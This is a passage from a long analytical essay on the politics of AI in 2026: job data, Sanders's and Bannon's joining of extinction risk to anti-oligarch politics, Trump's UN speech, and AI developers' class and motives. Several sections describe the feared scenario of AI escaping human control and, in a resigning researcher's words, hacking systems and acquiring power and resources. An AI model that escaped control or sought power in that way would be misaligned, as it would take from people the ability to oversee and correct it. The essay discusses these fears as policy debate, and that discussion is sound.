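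Campaigners often quote an older figure from this research and get it slightly wrong. Sanders wrote of a 16 percent decline in employment for young workers in exposed jobs, and Jacobin wrote in a caption that their employment "fell 16 percent in just over a year". The decline was relative to less exposed occupations and happened over almost three years.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that something else probably explains it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since ruled out some alternatives, because the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for remote work and interest rates. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues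 call their results descriptive, which seems right, though the gap keeps widening in the jobs where AI does the work, as one would expect if AI were responsible for much of it.

The French results seem more reassuring. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. It also found that young people's permanent hires had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

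Hiring can fall this far without any fall in the number of jobs, because fewer people were also leaving their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and ten leave each year, so it hires ten replacements. If only seven leave, it hires seven, so hiring drops by 30 percent and the firm still has 100 employees. This is bad for a graduate looking for a first job, but the owners haven't replaced any workers with AI.

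The American and French studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. The American study counted young people in exposed jobs, while the French one counted new contracts and then compared whole firms, where a fall in the number of 23-year-olds may be too small to show up. An Irish government report, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, also found effects "mainly through changes in hiring and entry". *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, is more cautious. It explains that AI can replace some workers while making others productive enough that firms want more of them, and says it is too early to tell which effect is larger, partly because firms still use AI only modestly.

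Employers do expect job cuts. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France expected, on the whole, that AI would moderately reduce employment over the next three years. Lovely cites a World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40 percent of large employers planned to reduce their workforce by 2030 because of automation. When the forum announced the same survey, it focused on 78 million new job opportunities.

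Labour's share of national income, which is total pay and benefits divided by everything the country earns, tests a claim about owners and workers more directly than job counts do, because it can fall while everyone stays employed. The Senate staff offer a rough substitute. Since 1973, they say, American productivity has risen by 150 percent and corporate profits by more than 370 percent, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. Nearly all of this period came before ChatGPT. The figures suggest that owners have done much better than workers, but they exaggerate the difference, because the pay figures leave out managers and benefits, and weekly pay also falls when people work fewer hours.

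The staff also cite economists at MIT and Boston University who attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in America's wage structure over four decades to the falling relative pay of people who did routine work in rapidly automating industries. This is good evidence that automation can hold down wages, but it compares groups of workers and does not show how much of the difference went to owners. Lovely cites the valuations of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were worth $140 million to $167 million per employee, while the most valuable companies of recent decades reached $30 million at most. These valuations reflect what investors hope to earn, which may depend on replacing workers who still have their jobs.

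### How a fraud could take jobs

Many writers on the left believe that AI threatens workers and doesn't work very well. The economist Marty Hart-Landsberg (2026), for example, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that language models cannot lead to AGI, that businesses have found AI agents costly and unreliable, and that no "jobs apocalypse" is coming. He also says that when employers bring these systems into newsrooms, schools and hospitals, the results are often disastrous for workers and the public.

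These claims are compatible, because a tool can be worse than a worker and still be profitable. If a company replaces its call centre with a chatbot that solves fewer problems, the company saves the wages and its customers put up with the failures. An employer can also use a bad tool to make a job worse, for example by replacing a translator with a lower-paid person who corrects a machine's output, or by telling staff that a machine could soon replace them. Gizmodo notes that some companies may be blaming AI for layoffs they wanted anyway. Kirk, writing about the people who rate and correct AI output, describes a labour market that "reorganizes and devalues work under the illusion of automation".

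In his version of this argument, Teles calls the jobs apocalypse a marketing strategy and predicts that AI will instead de-skill work and push down wages. So far the American data point the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, with little change in base pay. But their figures exclude bonuses and cover less than four years. Employers also often find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut somebody's salary, so Teles may yet be right.

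The claim that AI tools work poorly is also getting harder to defend. Christopher Webb begins his Jacobin review of *Obsolete* with a friend, a software engineer, whose colleagues now respond to any hard problem by asking, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Claude, Anthropic's model, usually solves it within minutes, and the friend has begun to feel interchangeable.

In *The left is missing out on AI*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused the left of refusing to take AI seriously. He quoted the Nation, the New Republic, the New York Review of Books and n+1 describing language models as machines that calculate or rearrange text without understanding it. He also quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". He argued that people on the left had borrowed this idea from academics such as Emily Bender and now considered the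 question of what AI can do settled. He wrote that they were free to hate AI, but that they couldn't do anything about it if they ignored it.

His examples are good evidence about left-wing magazines but weaker evidence about the left as a whole. He made an exception for Sanders and could also have made one for the unions already negotiating over AI. By September the Nation itself had published an article telling "AI risk deniers" that their time was up.

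In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy of TechEquity replies to Kagan-Kans and mostly agrees with him. TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations in California. Bracy accepts Brian Merchant's point that the left is doing better on AI than its critics think, but gives much of the credit to the "almost comically villainous" way AI billionaires talk. She thinks progressives rely too heavily on abstractions such as corporate power and algorithmic bias, while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She says the argument over whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already changing society.

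That is true of a campaign for better contracts or against surveillance at work, but the choice of larger remedies does depend on what AI will be able to do. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. While AI remains a tool that requires human workers, unions can bargain over it as the dockworkers did. If AI could do most paid work, a strike would cost the owners very little, and giving a company's employees 20 percent of its stock would not help people without jobs.

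## Sanders, Bannon and the joining of extinction risk to anti-oligarch politics

Stock and board seats are of little use to workers if nobody can control the AI. During 2026 Bernie Sanders and several other politicians joined the two worries in one argument, which blames a few billionaires for the danger that AI will kill everyone or escape human control. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI that surpasses human intelligence could escape human control, with catastrophic results.
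2. A handful of very rich people decide how fast companies build it.
3. Those people get the wealth and power if it works, while everyone shares the danger.
4. So they will go faster than the public would choose.
5. So somebody else should make the decision.

Economists have long said that people take too many risks when others bear part of the losses. Suppose a project has a 90 percent chance of earning its owners $1 trillion and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs the owners $1 trillion and everybody else $19 trillion. On average the owners gain $0.8 trillion, so they go ahead, but society as a whole loses $1.1 trillion.

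This reasoning fits mass unemployment or a bailout better than extinction, because an AI that killed everybody would kill the owners too. Their deaths would be a tiny part of the total harm, but presumably a part they care about, so greed alone doesn't explain why they would take the risk. They might also think the danger is small, or expect a rival to build the AI anyway.

The conclusion also assumes that whoever takes over would be more careful. An article from the progressive news site Common Dreams accepts that AI may pursue its objectives in ways its makers did not intend, and asks, "aligned with whom?" A system that perfectly obeyed a dictator or a profit-seeking company could still be terrible for humanity. That danger is a good reason to care who owns AI, but it is separate from loss of control. A public laboratory that didn't know how to control its AI could lose control of it just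 as a private one could.

### Sanders's shift

Sanders was already attacking "oligarchs" in October 2025, in the title of his Senate staff's report on AI and jobs, but its remedies were meant to protect workers. Six months later, Sanders (2026) listed seven dangers of AI in *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI*, published in the Nation. He put "an unaccountable global oligarchy" first and job losses second. Loss of human control came last, after isolation, surveillance, war and damage to the environment, and he raised it as a question. He attributed the idea that AI may soon surpass human intelligence to "some Big Tech CEOs".

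Sanders also lists extinction last in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, but there he relies on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio instead of chief executives. He writes that Americans "don't trust the AI oligarchs" and cites a poll in which only 5 percent thought the people leading AI development represented their interests.

Both articles name the same four billionaires: Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison. Sanders seems to have chosen them for their fortunes, since he leaves out Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run two of the leading AI companies. In the op-ed he also cites Musk as one of more than 1,000 experts who called for a pause in 2023. Sanders can blame Musk and still cite his warning, but this is awkward for anyone who wants to judge warnings by the wealth of the people who give them.

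Sanders's proposals changed more than his choice of whom to blame. The op-ed promotes a bill, written with the New York congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to stop the construction of new data centres until the country has strong safeguards. NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026) recounts that in June he was arguing for a public stake in the largest AI companies. In September he and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. A government that owned part of OpenAI would share in its profits, and would lose money by stopping it from building superintelligence. Sanders can consistently want both the stake and the ban, because the ban would leave plenty of other AI for the public to own.

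By then he had stopped treating loss of control as an open question. On 15 September he said that AI which surpassed human intelligence "will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". He still warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and still blamed the billionaires, but he had added extinction to his existing case against concentrated wealth.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

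Sanders was speaking in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reports that several hundred people came. In March the institute had issued 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that AI companies should be accountable, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

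The guest list was unusually broad. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed expected speakers including Jacob Coxon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, Salvatore Cordileone, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves. The actress Ashley Judd talked about AI's bias against women, and the institute's own experts discussed automated weapons and superintelligence. The programme therefore covered both extinction risk and the present harms that some people think extinction warnings distract from.

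The institute paid for the campaign, and most of its wealth came from Vitalik Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency, so David Sacks could fairly have called it a billionaire-funded campaign against billionaires. That is embarrassing for the organisers, but it doesn't affect whether the people who control AI companies have too much power.

Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Sanders said "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI. He welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to slow down but called them only a start, saying that someone speeding towards a cliff needs to "hit the brakes". He also challenged AI chief executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who want strong rules.

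Steve Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He accused the chief executives of trying to turn the crisis to their advantage. He said they wanted to "socialize all the risk with the American people", including any bailouts, and "keep all the upside". His complaint is almost exactly the economists' point about people who gamble at others' expense.

Bannon made a different accusation in a statement to Curi before the event, saying that the oligarchs had "lied from the beginning about the dangers of acceleration with zero guardrails". This is hard to believe of Altman and Amodei, who both signed the extinction statement in 2023. He would have a better case if he meant that people in the industry had fought the guardrails, since OpenAI's president helped to fund a super PAC that opposes tougher AI laws. Bannon's charge that the companies hid the danger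 for money is also nearly the reverse of the one from critics who say the companies exaggerate it as a sales pitch.

### Bannon's version

Bannon was hostile to technology billionaires well before the alarm of September 2026. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, he gave NPR an interview, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025), as billionaires surrounded the president-elect. (MAGA is Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement.) In another interview that April (Inskeep, 2025), he described the economy he wanted. Manufacturing would return to the United States, and one parent's job would support a family, so that the other could stay at home with the children if they wished.

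Neither interview was about AI, but they help to explain what Bannon fears from it. If a job holds a family together, machines that do the work are a threat even if they make the country richer, and a government cheque or a 32-hour week would not obviously make up for the loss. Bannon also speaks of citizens where Sanders often speaks of workers. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he said at the assembly (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

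Another strand of right-wing opposition is about what it means to be human. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Bannon's War Room programme, published *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* in 2023. Transhumanism is the hope that people will use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds, perhaps by merging with machines. Allen treats it as a rival religion in which a superintelligent machine takes the place of God. Bannon used similar language in the title of a War Room episode about stopping "the AI Oligarchs From Stealing Humanity".

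A Christian who believes that God made humans in his own image might regard a superintelligence as an idol even if it did everything its owners asked. This objection doesn't depend on the chance of extinction or on who owns the companies. It would also apply to a publicly owned superintelligence or a brain implant available to everyone, which many on the left would accept.

The American right is divided over AI. In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, told Bannon on War Room that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on the issue. According to Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, Marc Andreessen led the coalition that wanted faster development, and the other three had united against it. This may be part of why Bannon looks to the president for a remedy. He has some hope of winning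 an argument inside Trump's movement, but much less of leading a majority in Congress.

### Torres's argument from consent

In the Truthdig article *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), a prominent critic of longtermism, objects that AI companies are "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies" without the people's consent, despite "making noises about respecting democracy". One can make this objection without saying anything about greed.

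The moral principle behind this is that anyone who wants to do something that might kill other people needs their agreement, or at least the agreement of a government that answers to them. A surgeon who operated on a sleeping patient without asking would wrong the patient, even if the surgeon worked for free and the operation went well. Likewise, an AI company run by selfless people who only wanted to cure cancer would have no right to risk everyone's life without permission. Torres's objection therefore holds even if the executives are sincere. It also applies to a risk that the executives share with everyone else, which the argument about greed has trouble explaining.

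Torres's argument for requiring consent depends on the size of the danger, on which people disagree most, and not on anyone's motives. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking each one for permission, but legislatures make the rules for driving, and the chance that a given driver will kill a given pedestrian is minute. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction is roughly right, the case for requiring consent is overwhelming. If the chance is one in a billion, AI is more like driving.

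It is also unclear what would count as consent. A company could argue that the American public consented by electing Trump, who rejects new federal rules. But few people voted on this question, and nobody outside the United States had a vote. Sanders complained at the assembly that the public had had practically no say in the AI revolution despite living in a supposed democracy, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026). His permanent ban goes further than requiring consent, because a fully informed public could decide to take the risk.

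### Trump's speech at the United Nations

That month, before the United Nations General Assembly met, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted the countries that lead in AI to share information about emerging risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

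Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). On the American right, "globalist" usually means a member of an international elite that puts institutions like the UN ahead of its own country. Trump also said that "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all".

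These claims, like Sanders's, are about elites. Trump accuses the people who want regulation of seeking power over a technology that is not theirs, and of having already raised a false alarm about the climate. The second accusation fits a few of them. Ocasio-Cortez, whose 2019 remark is probably the source of the 12 years, has spoken out about both dangers, and so has Guterres. It hardly fits Coxon and Hubinger, who raised the alarm about AI from inside Anthropic. Trump's example is also a bad one, since scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet. Even a group that had been wrong about the climate could be right about AI, and its members' record would not show whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

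Trump accepts some control of AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "actually amazing, but we have to be careful", and he promised that the Justice Department would watch it closely. Earlier that month he had called the existential threat a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. He also boasted that his administration had criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and singled out Amodei, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

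| | Main danger | Who is to blame | Who should act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders | Loss of jobs, democracy and human control | Billionaires who own and direct AI companies | Congress, with a treaty between the United States and China |
| Bannon | Loss of control to AI, to the oligarchs or to China | The oligarchs and the Chinese Communist Party | The president |
| Trump | Foreign control of AI, and losing the lead to China | "Globalists" and people who warned about the climate | The president and the Justice Department |

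Bannon therefore disagrees with Trump about the danger but agrees with him about who should have the power to deal with it. They also have different opponents in mind. Bannon objects to oligarchs because they have too much money and power, while Trump objects to globalists because he thinks they have the wrong loyalties. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called the industry's fears overblown, and Roytburg reports that Huang and Altman were expected at Trump's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Guterres, who owns no AI company, fits Trump's description of the enemy much better than Huang does.

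Merchant thinks Trump's story about AI as an instrument of American power is losing to the extinction story, partly because Trump's supporters increasingly disagree with him about AI. Trump announced that the government would now call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". If the name catches on, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on AI.

### What a law would have to settle

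Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's labour secretary, writes in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) that anger at a rigged system is the most powerful force in American politics and that AI has become "Exhibit A". Anger at a shared enemy may win votes for candidates who disagree about what to do next, but lawmakers have to choose a specific policy when they write a law.

China would divide Sanders and Bannon quickly. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, objects that if the United States stops developing AI, "We will lose the race." Sanders's answer is a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, so that both countries stop. Bannon instead wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Offering China chips in exchange for a treaty might combine the two approaches, but Bannon, who wants "no free ride off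 American technology", would probably see that as a surrender. Sanders would also have trouble getting Beijing to sign anything during the quarantine Bannon has in mind.

They would also have to decide whom to trust with the power to stop a company. Bannon said that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", so the remedy would "have to be executive action", which needs no new law. That would leave the decision to Trump, who had called the danger a hoax the day before. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Going through Congress would only partly solve this problem for Sanders, because the president's officials would enforce the law. Sanders would want detailed duties that a hostile president could not waive, and Bannon might well resist limiting Trump's power in this way.

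Other members of the alliance have narrower aims. Weingarten held up as a model an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that protects students' data and gives teachers information about how the technology works. Those terms make sense only if schools keep using AI. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety, the kind of trade Congress often uses to build majorities.

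A simple prohibition would probably hold the alliance together longest. Sanders, Bannon and an evangelical pastor can all support a ban on superintelligence without agreeing on who would have owned it, what the profits should pay for or how families ought to live. A pause that lasts until the country has a safety regime is harder to agree on, because whoever writes the regime would have to decide which AI is acceptable and who may build it.

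## What is known of AI developers' class position and motives

Nearly everyone in this dispute claims to be fighting an elite. Sanders and Bannon mean billionaires, Sacks means rich donors and the experts they pay, and Trump means globalists. They can all find examples among the people who build and study AI, because "elite" and "class" have several meanings. The same person can be powerful in one sense and an ordinary employee in another.

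### Three definitions of class

Marxists define class by ownership. Owners can live on what their property earns, while workers have to sell their labour, however well it pays. Many sociologists instead define class by occupation, which covers the work people do and whether they give or take orders. In 1977 Barbara and John Ehrenreich used the name "professional-managerial class" for educated employees, such as engineers and administrators, who own little capital but plan or supervise other people's work. Class can also refer to where people studied, whom they know and what they believe. In AI, the relevant group in this sense is a fairly small network of technically educated people, called insiders in the table, who move between the companies, the safety nonprofits and a few universities.

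| | By ownership | By occupation | By education or milieu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | Owners | Executives | Insiders |
| Outside investors | Owners | Financiers and other companies' executives | Mixed |
| Researchers at AI companies | Workers who own some shares | Highly paid professionals | Insiders |
| Safety staff at nonprofits | Workers | Professionals | Insiders |
| Data workers | Workers | Low-paid service workers | Outsiders |

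A safety researcher at a nonprofit has more in common with a data worker in Nairobi than with Dario Amodei in what she owns, but more in common with Amodei in her social and professional circles. Sanders complains mainly about ownership and Sacks mainly about these circles, so they could agree on every fact about this researcher and still disagree about whether she belonged to the elite.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks the organisations that test AI models for danger by pointing to the social and political background of the people involved. It describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". Its evidence includes one safety researcher's past call for special restrictions on Donald Trump's speech online, and arguments for open borders by the head of METR, a group that evaluates Anthropic's models. These facts may show that the evaluators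 lean left, but they don't show what anyone earns or owns. A better objection would be that METR could gain work and influence from a law that forced AI companies to give evaluators access to their models, which is an ordinary material interest.

### Founders and investors

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in an $81 billion offering that made fortunes for its founders, early employees and investors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, 2026). Each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares, and a few weeks before the sale Lichtenberg valued each holding at $14 billion (*Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, 2026). If the company were valued at $2 trillion, each stake would be worth $27 billion to $29 billion, according to Kanchwala (*Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*),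 or about 1.4 percent of the company for each founder and a tenth for all seven.

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that Anthropic's founders are members of a company called Founder LLC, which owns a single "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the voting power. Public shareholders get one vote per share and can never outvote them.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is probably in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage, according to estimates reported by Fortune (2026), so it may well own more of the company than all the founders together without controlling it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on this investment, mostly because a new funding round raised Anthropic's valuation. It also profits as a supplier, since Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud computing over ten years.

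Other founders fit the ownership definition to different degrees, and Elon Musk fits it best. SpaceX, which had bought his AI company xAI, went public in June, and the sale briefly made him the world's first trillionaire, as the technology policy researcher Maréchal recounts in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026). Sam Altman was already rich from other investments and had an owner's power at OpenAI, but he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion two months later, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026).

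Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, though Kanchwala notes that the pledges are not binding. A founder who kept the pledge would still have $2.8 billion at the October valuation, and so would remain in the owning class. The pledges do weaken the idea that the founders mainly want money to spend on themselves.

### Employees and contractors

Researchers at the AI companies are workers in the sense that they have bosses and can lose their jobs, but shares make up much of their pay. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A researcher with a $400,000 salary and $3 million in shares would gain the equivalent of seven and a half years' salary if the share price doubled. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright called positions like this contradictory class locations, because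 the people in them share some interests with owners and some with workers.

Nonprofit safety staff usually have no shares in AI companies, but they do have a financial interest in AI being seen as dangerous, because donors would stop funding them if everyone decided it was safe. Their interests also differ from those of the companies. A law that stopped the development of superintelligence would hurt Anthropic's shareholders but could create more work for the people who check whether companies obey it.

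Data workers, who label examples and rate the models' answers, are paid far less than both groups. Time magazine found in 2023 that Kenyan workers whose labels helped make ChatGPT less toxic took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They worked for a contractor called Sama and read descriptions of child abuse and murder. A worker earning $2 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 3.5 million years to earn what an Anthropic founder's shares were worth in October. These workers help build AI, but almost nobody includes them when discussing what "AI developers" want.

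Some employees have organised against their employers. Professionals have usually objected to what the company was building rather than to their pay. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House to slow their companies down, which could have lowered the value of their shares. Data workers have more traditional grievances. In 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had worked for contractors of Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted to form a union.

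Owning shares can also lead employees to organise on a boss's behalf. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. Many probably trusted him more than they trusted the board. But his dismissal also put at risk a planned deal that would have let employees sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

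The researchers' bargaining power may not last. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus (the document describing a company to potential investors) is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that works, the company will need far fewer human researchers. Those with large shareholdings would then be simply owners, and the rest would be like any other workers whose jobs a machine can do.

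### Profit, power, ideology and fear

A founder can want money and control of a powerful technology, believe that building it is humanity's destiny, and fear it, all at the same time. Critics of the companies often treat greed and sincerity as alternatives. The private messages that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are unusually good evidence of such mixed motives, because the writers were not addressing investors or voters.

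In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". His argument expressed both a fear of AI and a reason to seek power over it. In the same email he suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people who worked on it got "startup-like compensation if it works". Two years later, fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they worried he could become a dictator through AGI, and asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Around the same time Brockman asked himself in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

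These messages show that all the motives were present, but not which one was strongest. Better evidence would come from decisions where two motives favour different choices. For example, a company that fears its product but would earn more by moving faster has to choose between caution and profit. Many decisions fit more than one motive. Anthropic's founders gave themselves a majority of the votes, which they could have done because they wanted power or because they feared that outside shareholders would make them cut spending on safety.

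Anthropic had an earlier safeguard of this kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. On his reading, the public's protection depends more on the founders' characters than the trust's name suggests.

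### TESCREAL

Some critics think ideology explains more than greed does. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for a bundle of overlapping beliefs they see behind the race to build AGI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians wanted to overcome death and every other natural limit, singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world abruptly, and cosmists hope our descendants will spread through the universe. Rationalism here means an online community, strongly influenced by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve human reasoning. In a 2024 article in First Monday, Gebru and Torres traced these beliefs to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement, which also wanted to improve the human species. They argued that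 engineers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead of AGI, because nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything.

Maréchal makes a fiercer version of the argument, describing an "AI cult" that expects to upload its members' minds and merge them with machines. She says its ultimate goal is to "automate away human labor, agency, creativity, and autonomy" and have oligarchs rule a permanent underclass. She thinks politicians and journalists have been too embarrassed to discuss such strange ideas, so billionaires act on them without much scrutiny.

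There is good evidence that ideas of this kind helped start the industry. In 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously, DeepMind's founders met one of their first backers, Peter Thiel, through a conference about the singularity. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Someone who only wanted to get rich in 2010 had many safer options than a company with no product and an aim most experts considered science fiction.

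The theory is weaker as an account of what people want now. Yudkowsky is a transhumanist and a rationalist, and he wants governments to ban the technology that Musk and Altman are building. If the same beliefs can lead one person to build superintelligence and another to campaign against it, they are a poor guide to what someone will do. The ideology also seems unnecessary to explain the motives of many powerful people in AI. Jensen Huang sells chips and Amazon sells computing, and an ordinary interest in profit explains both quite well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI after long careers in mainstream academic research.

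Maréchal also exaggerates what the companies say they are building. She defines AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", but OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work and mentions neither sentience nor omnipotence. Her evidence that the companies' leaders want a permanent underclass is mostly about what their projects might lead to, and AGI could cause mass unemployment without anybody wanting it. Even if the fear of superintelligence did descend from eugenics, that wouldn't make it wrong, because a superintelligence could still escape control.

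### What developers believed and what they did

Several leaders expressed the fear before they had AI products to sell. Amodei was debating it in 2013, and in February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He helped to found OpenAI later that year. Such beliefs are also common among AI researchers. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, between about 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Since so many researchers take the risk seriously, at least some of the leaders probably do too.

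This is strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of good conduct, because the same people then built the thing they had called a threat. They usually explain that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. That may be true, but a person who wanted the money and the power would also like to believe it, and believing it gets easier as their shares gain value.

Companies' statements to investors are also useful evidence, because a prospectus would be a natural place for warnings of extinction if they were a sales pitch. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. This is more surprising because a prospectus is supposed to tell investors about risks. According to Maréchal, SpaceX's pitch to investors relies heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence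 is near. Both companies apparently wanted investors to think about the power of AI, and Anthropic, at least, did not want them to think much about the risk that it could kill them.

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the stock offering, Amodei announced a decision that seems to put fear ahead of profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.) He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

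A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to delay training for six weeks and let its rivals gain ground, as Anthropic did. The decision also went further than the company's prospectus, which Mowshowitz had understood to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But by his figures Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford to wait, and the announcement may have earned it some goodwill with regulators and the public. It also continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders are willing to make some sacrifice for safety, but poor evidence that they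 would do so if it threatened the company's position.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, announced in seven posts on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) quotes him as saying that they were building systems that would soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon also wrote that executives tried to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private. He said Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so it had to get there first. He thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models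 more capable.

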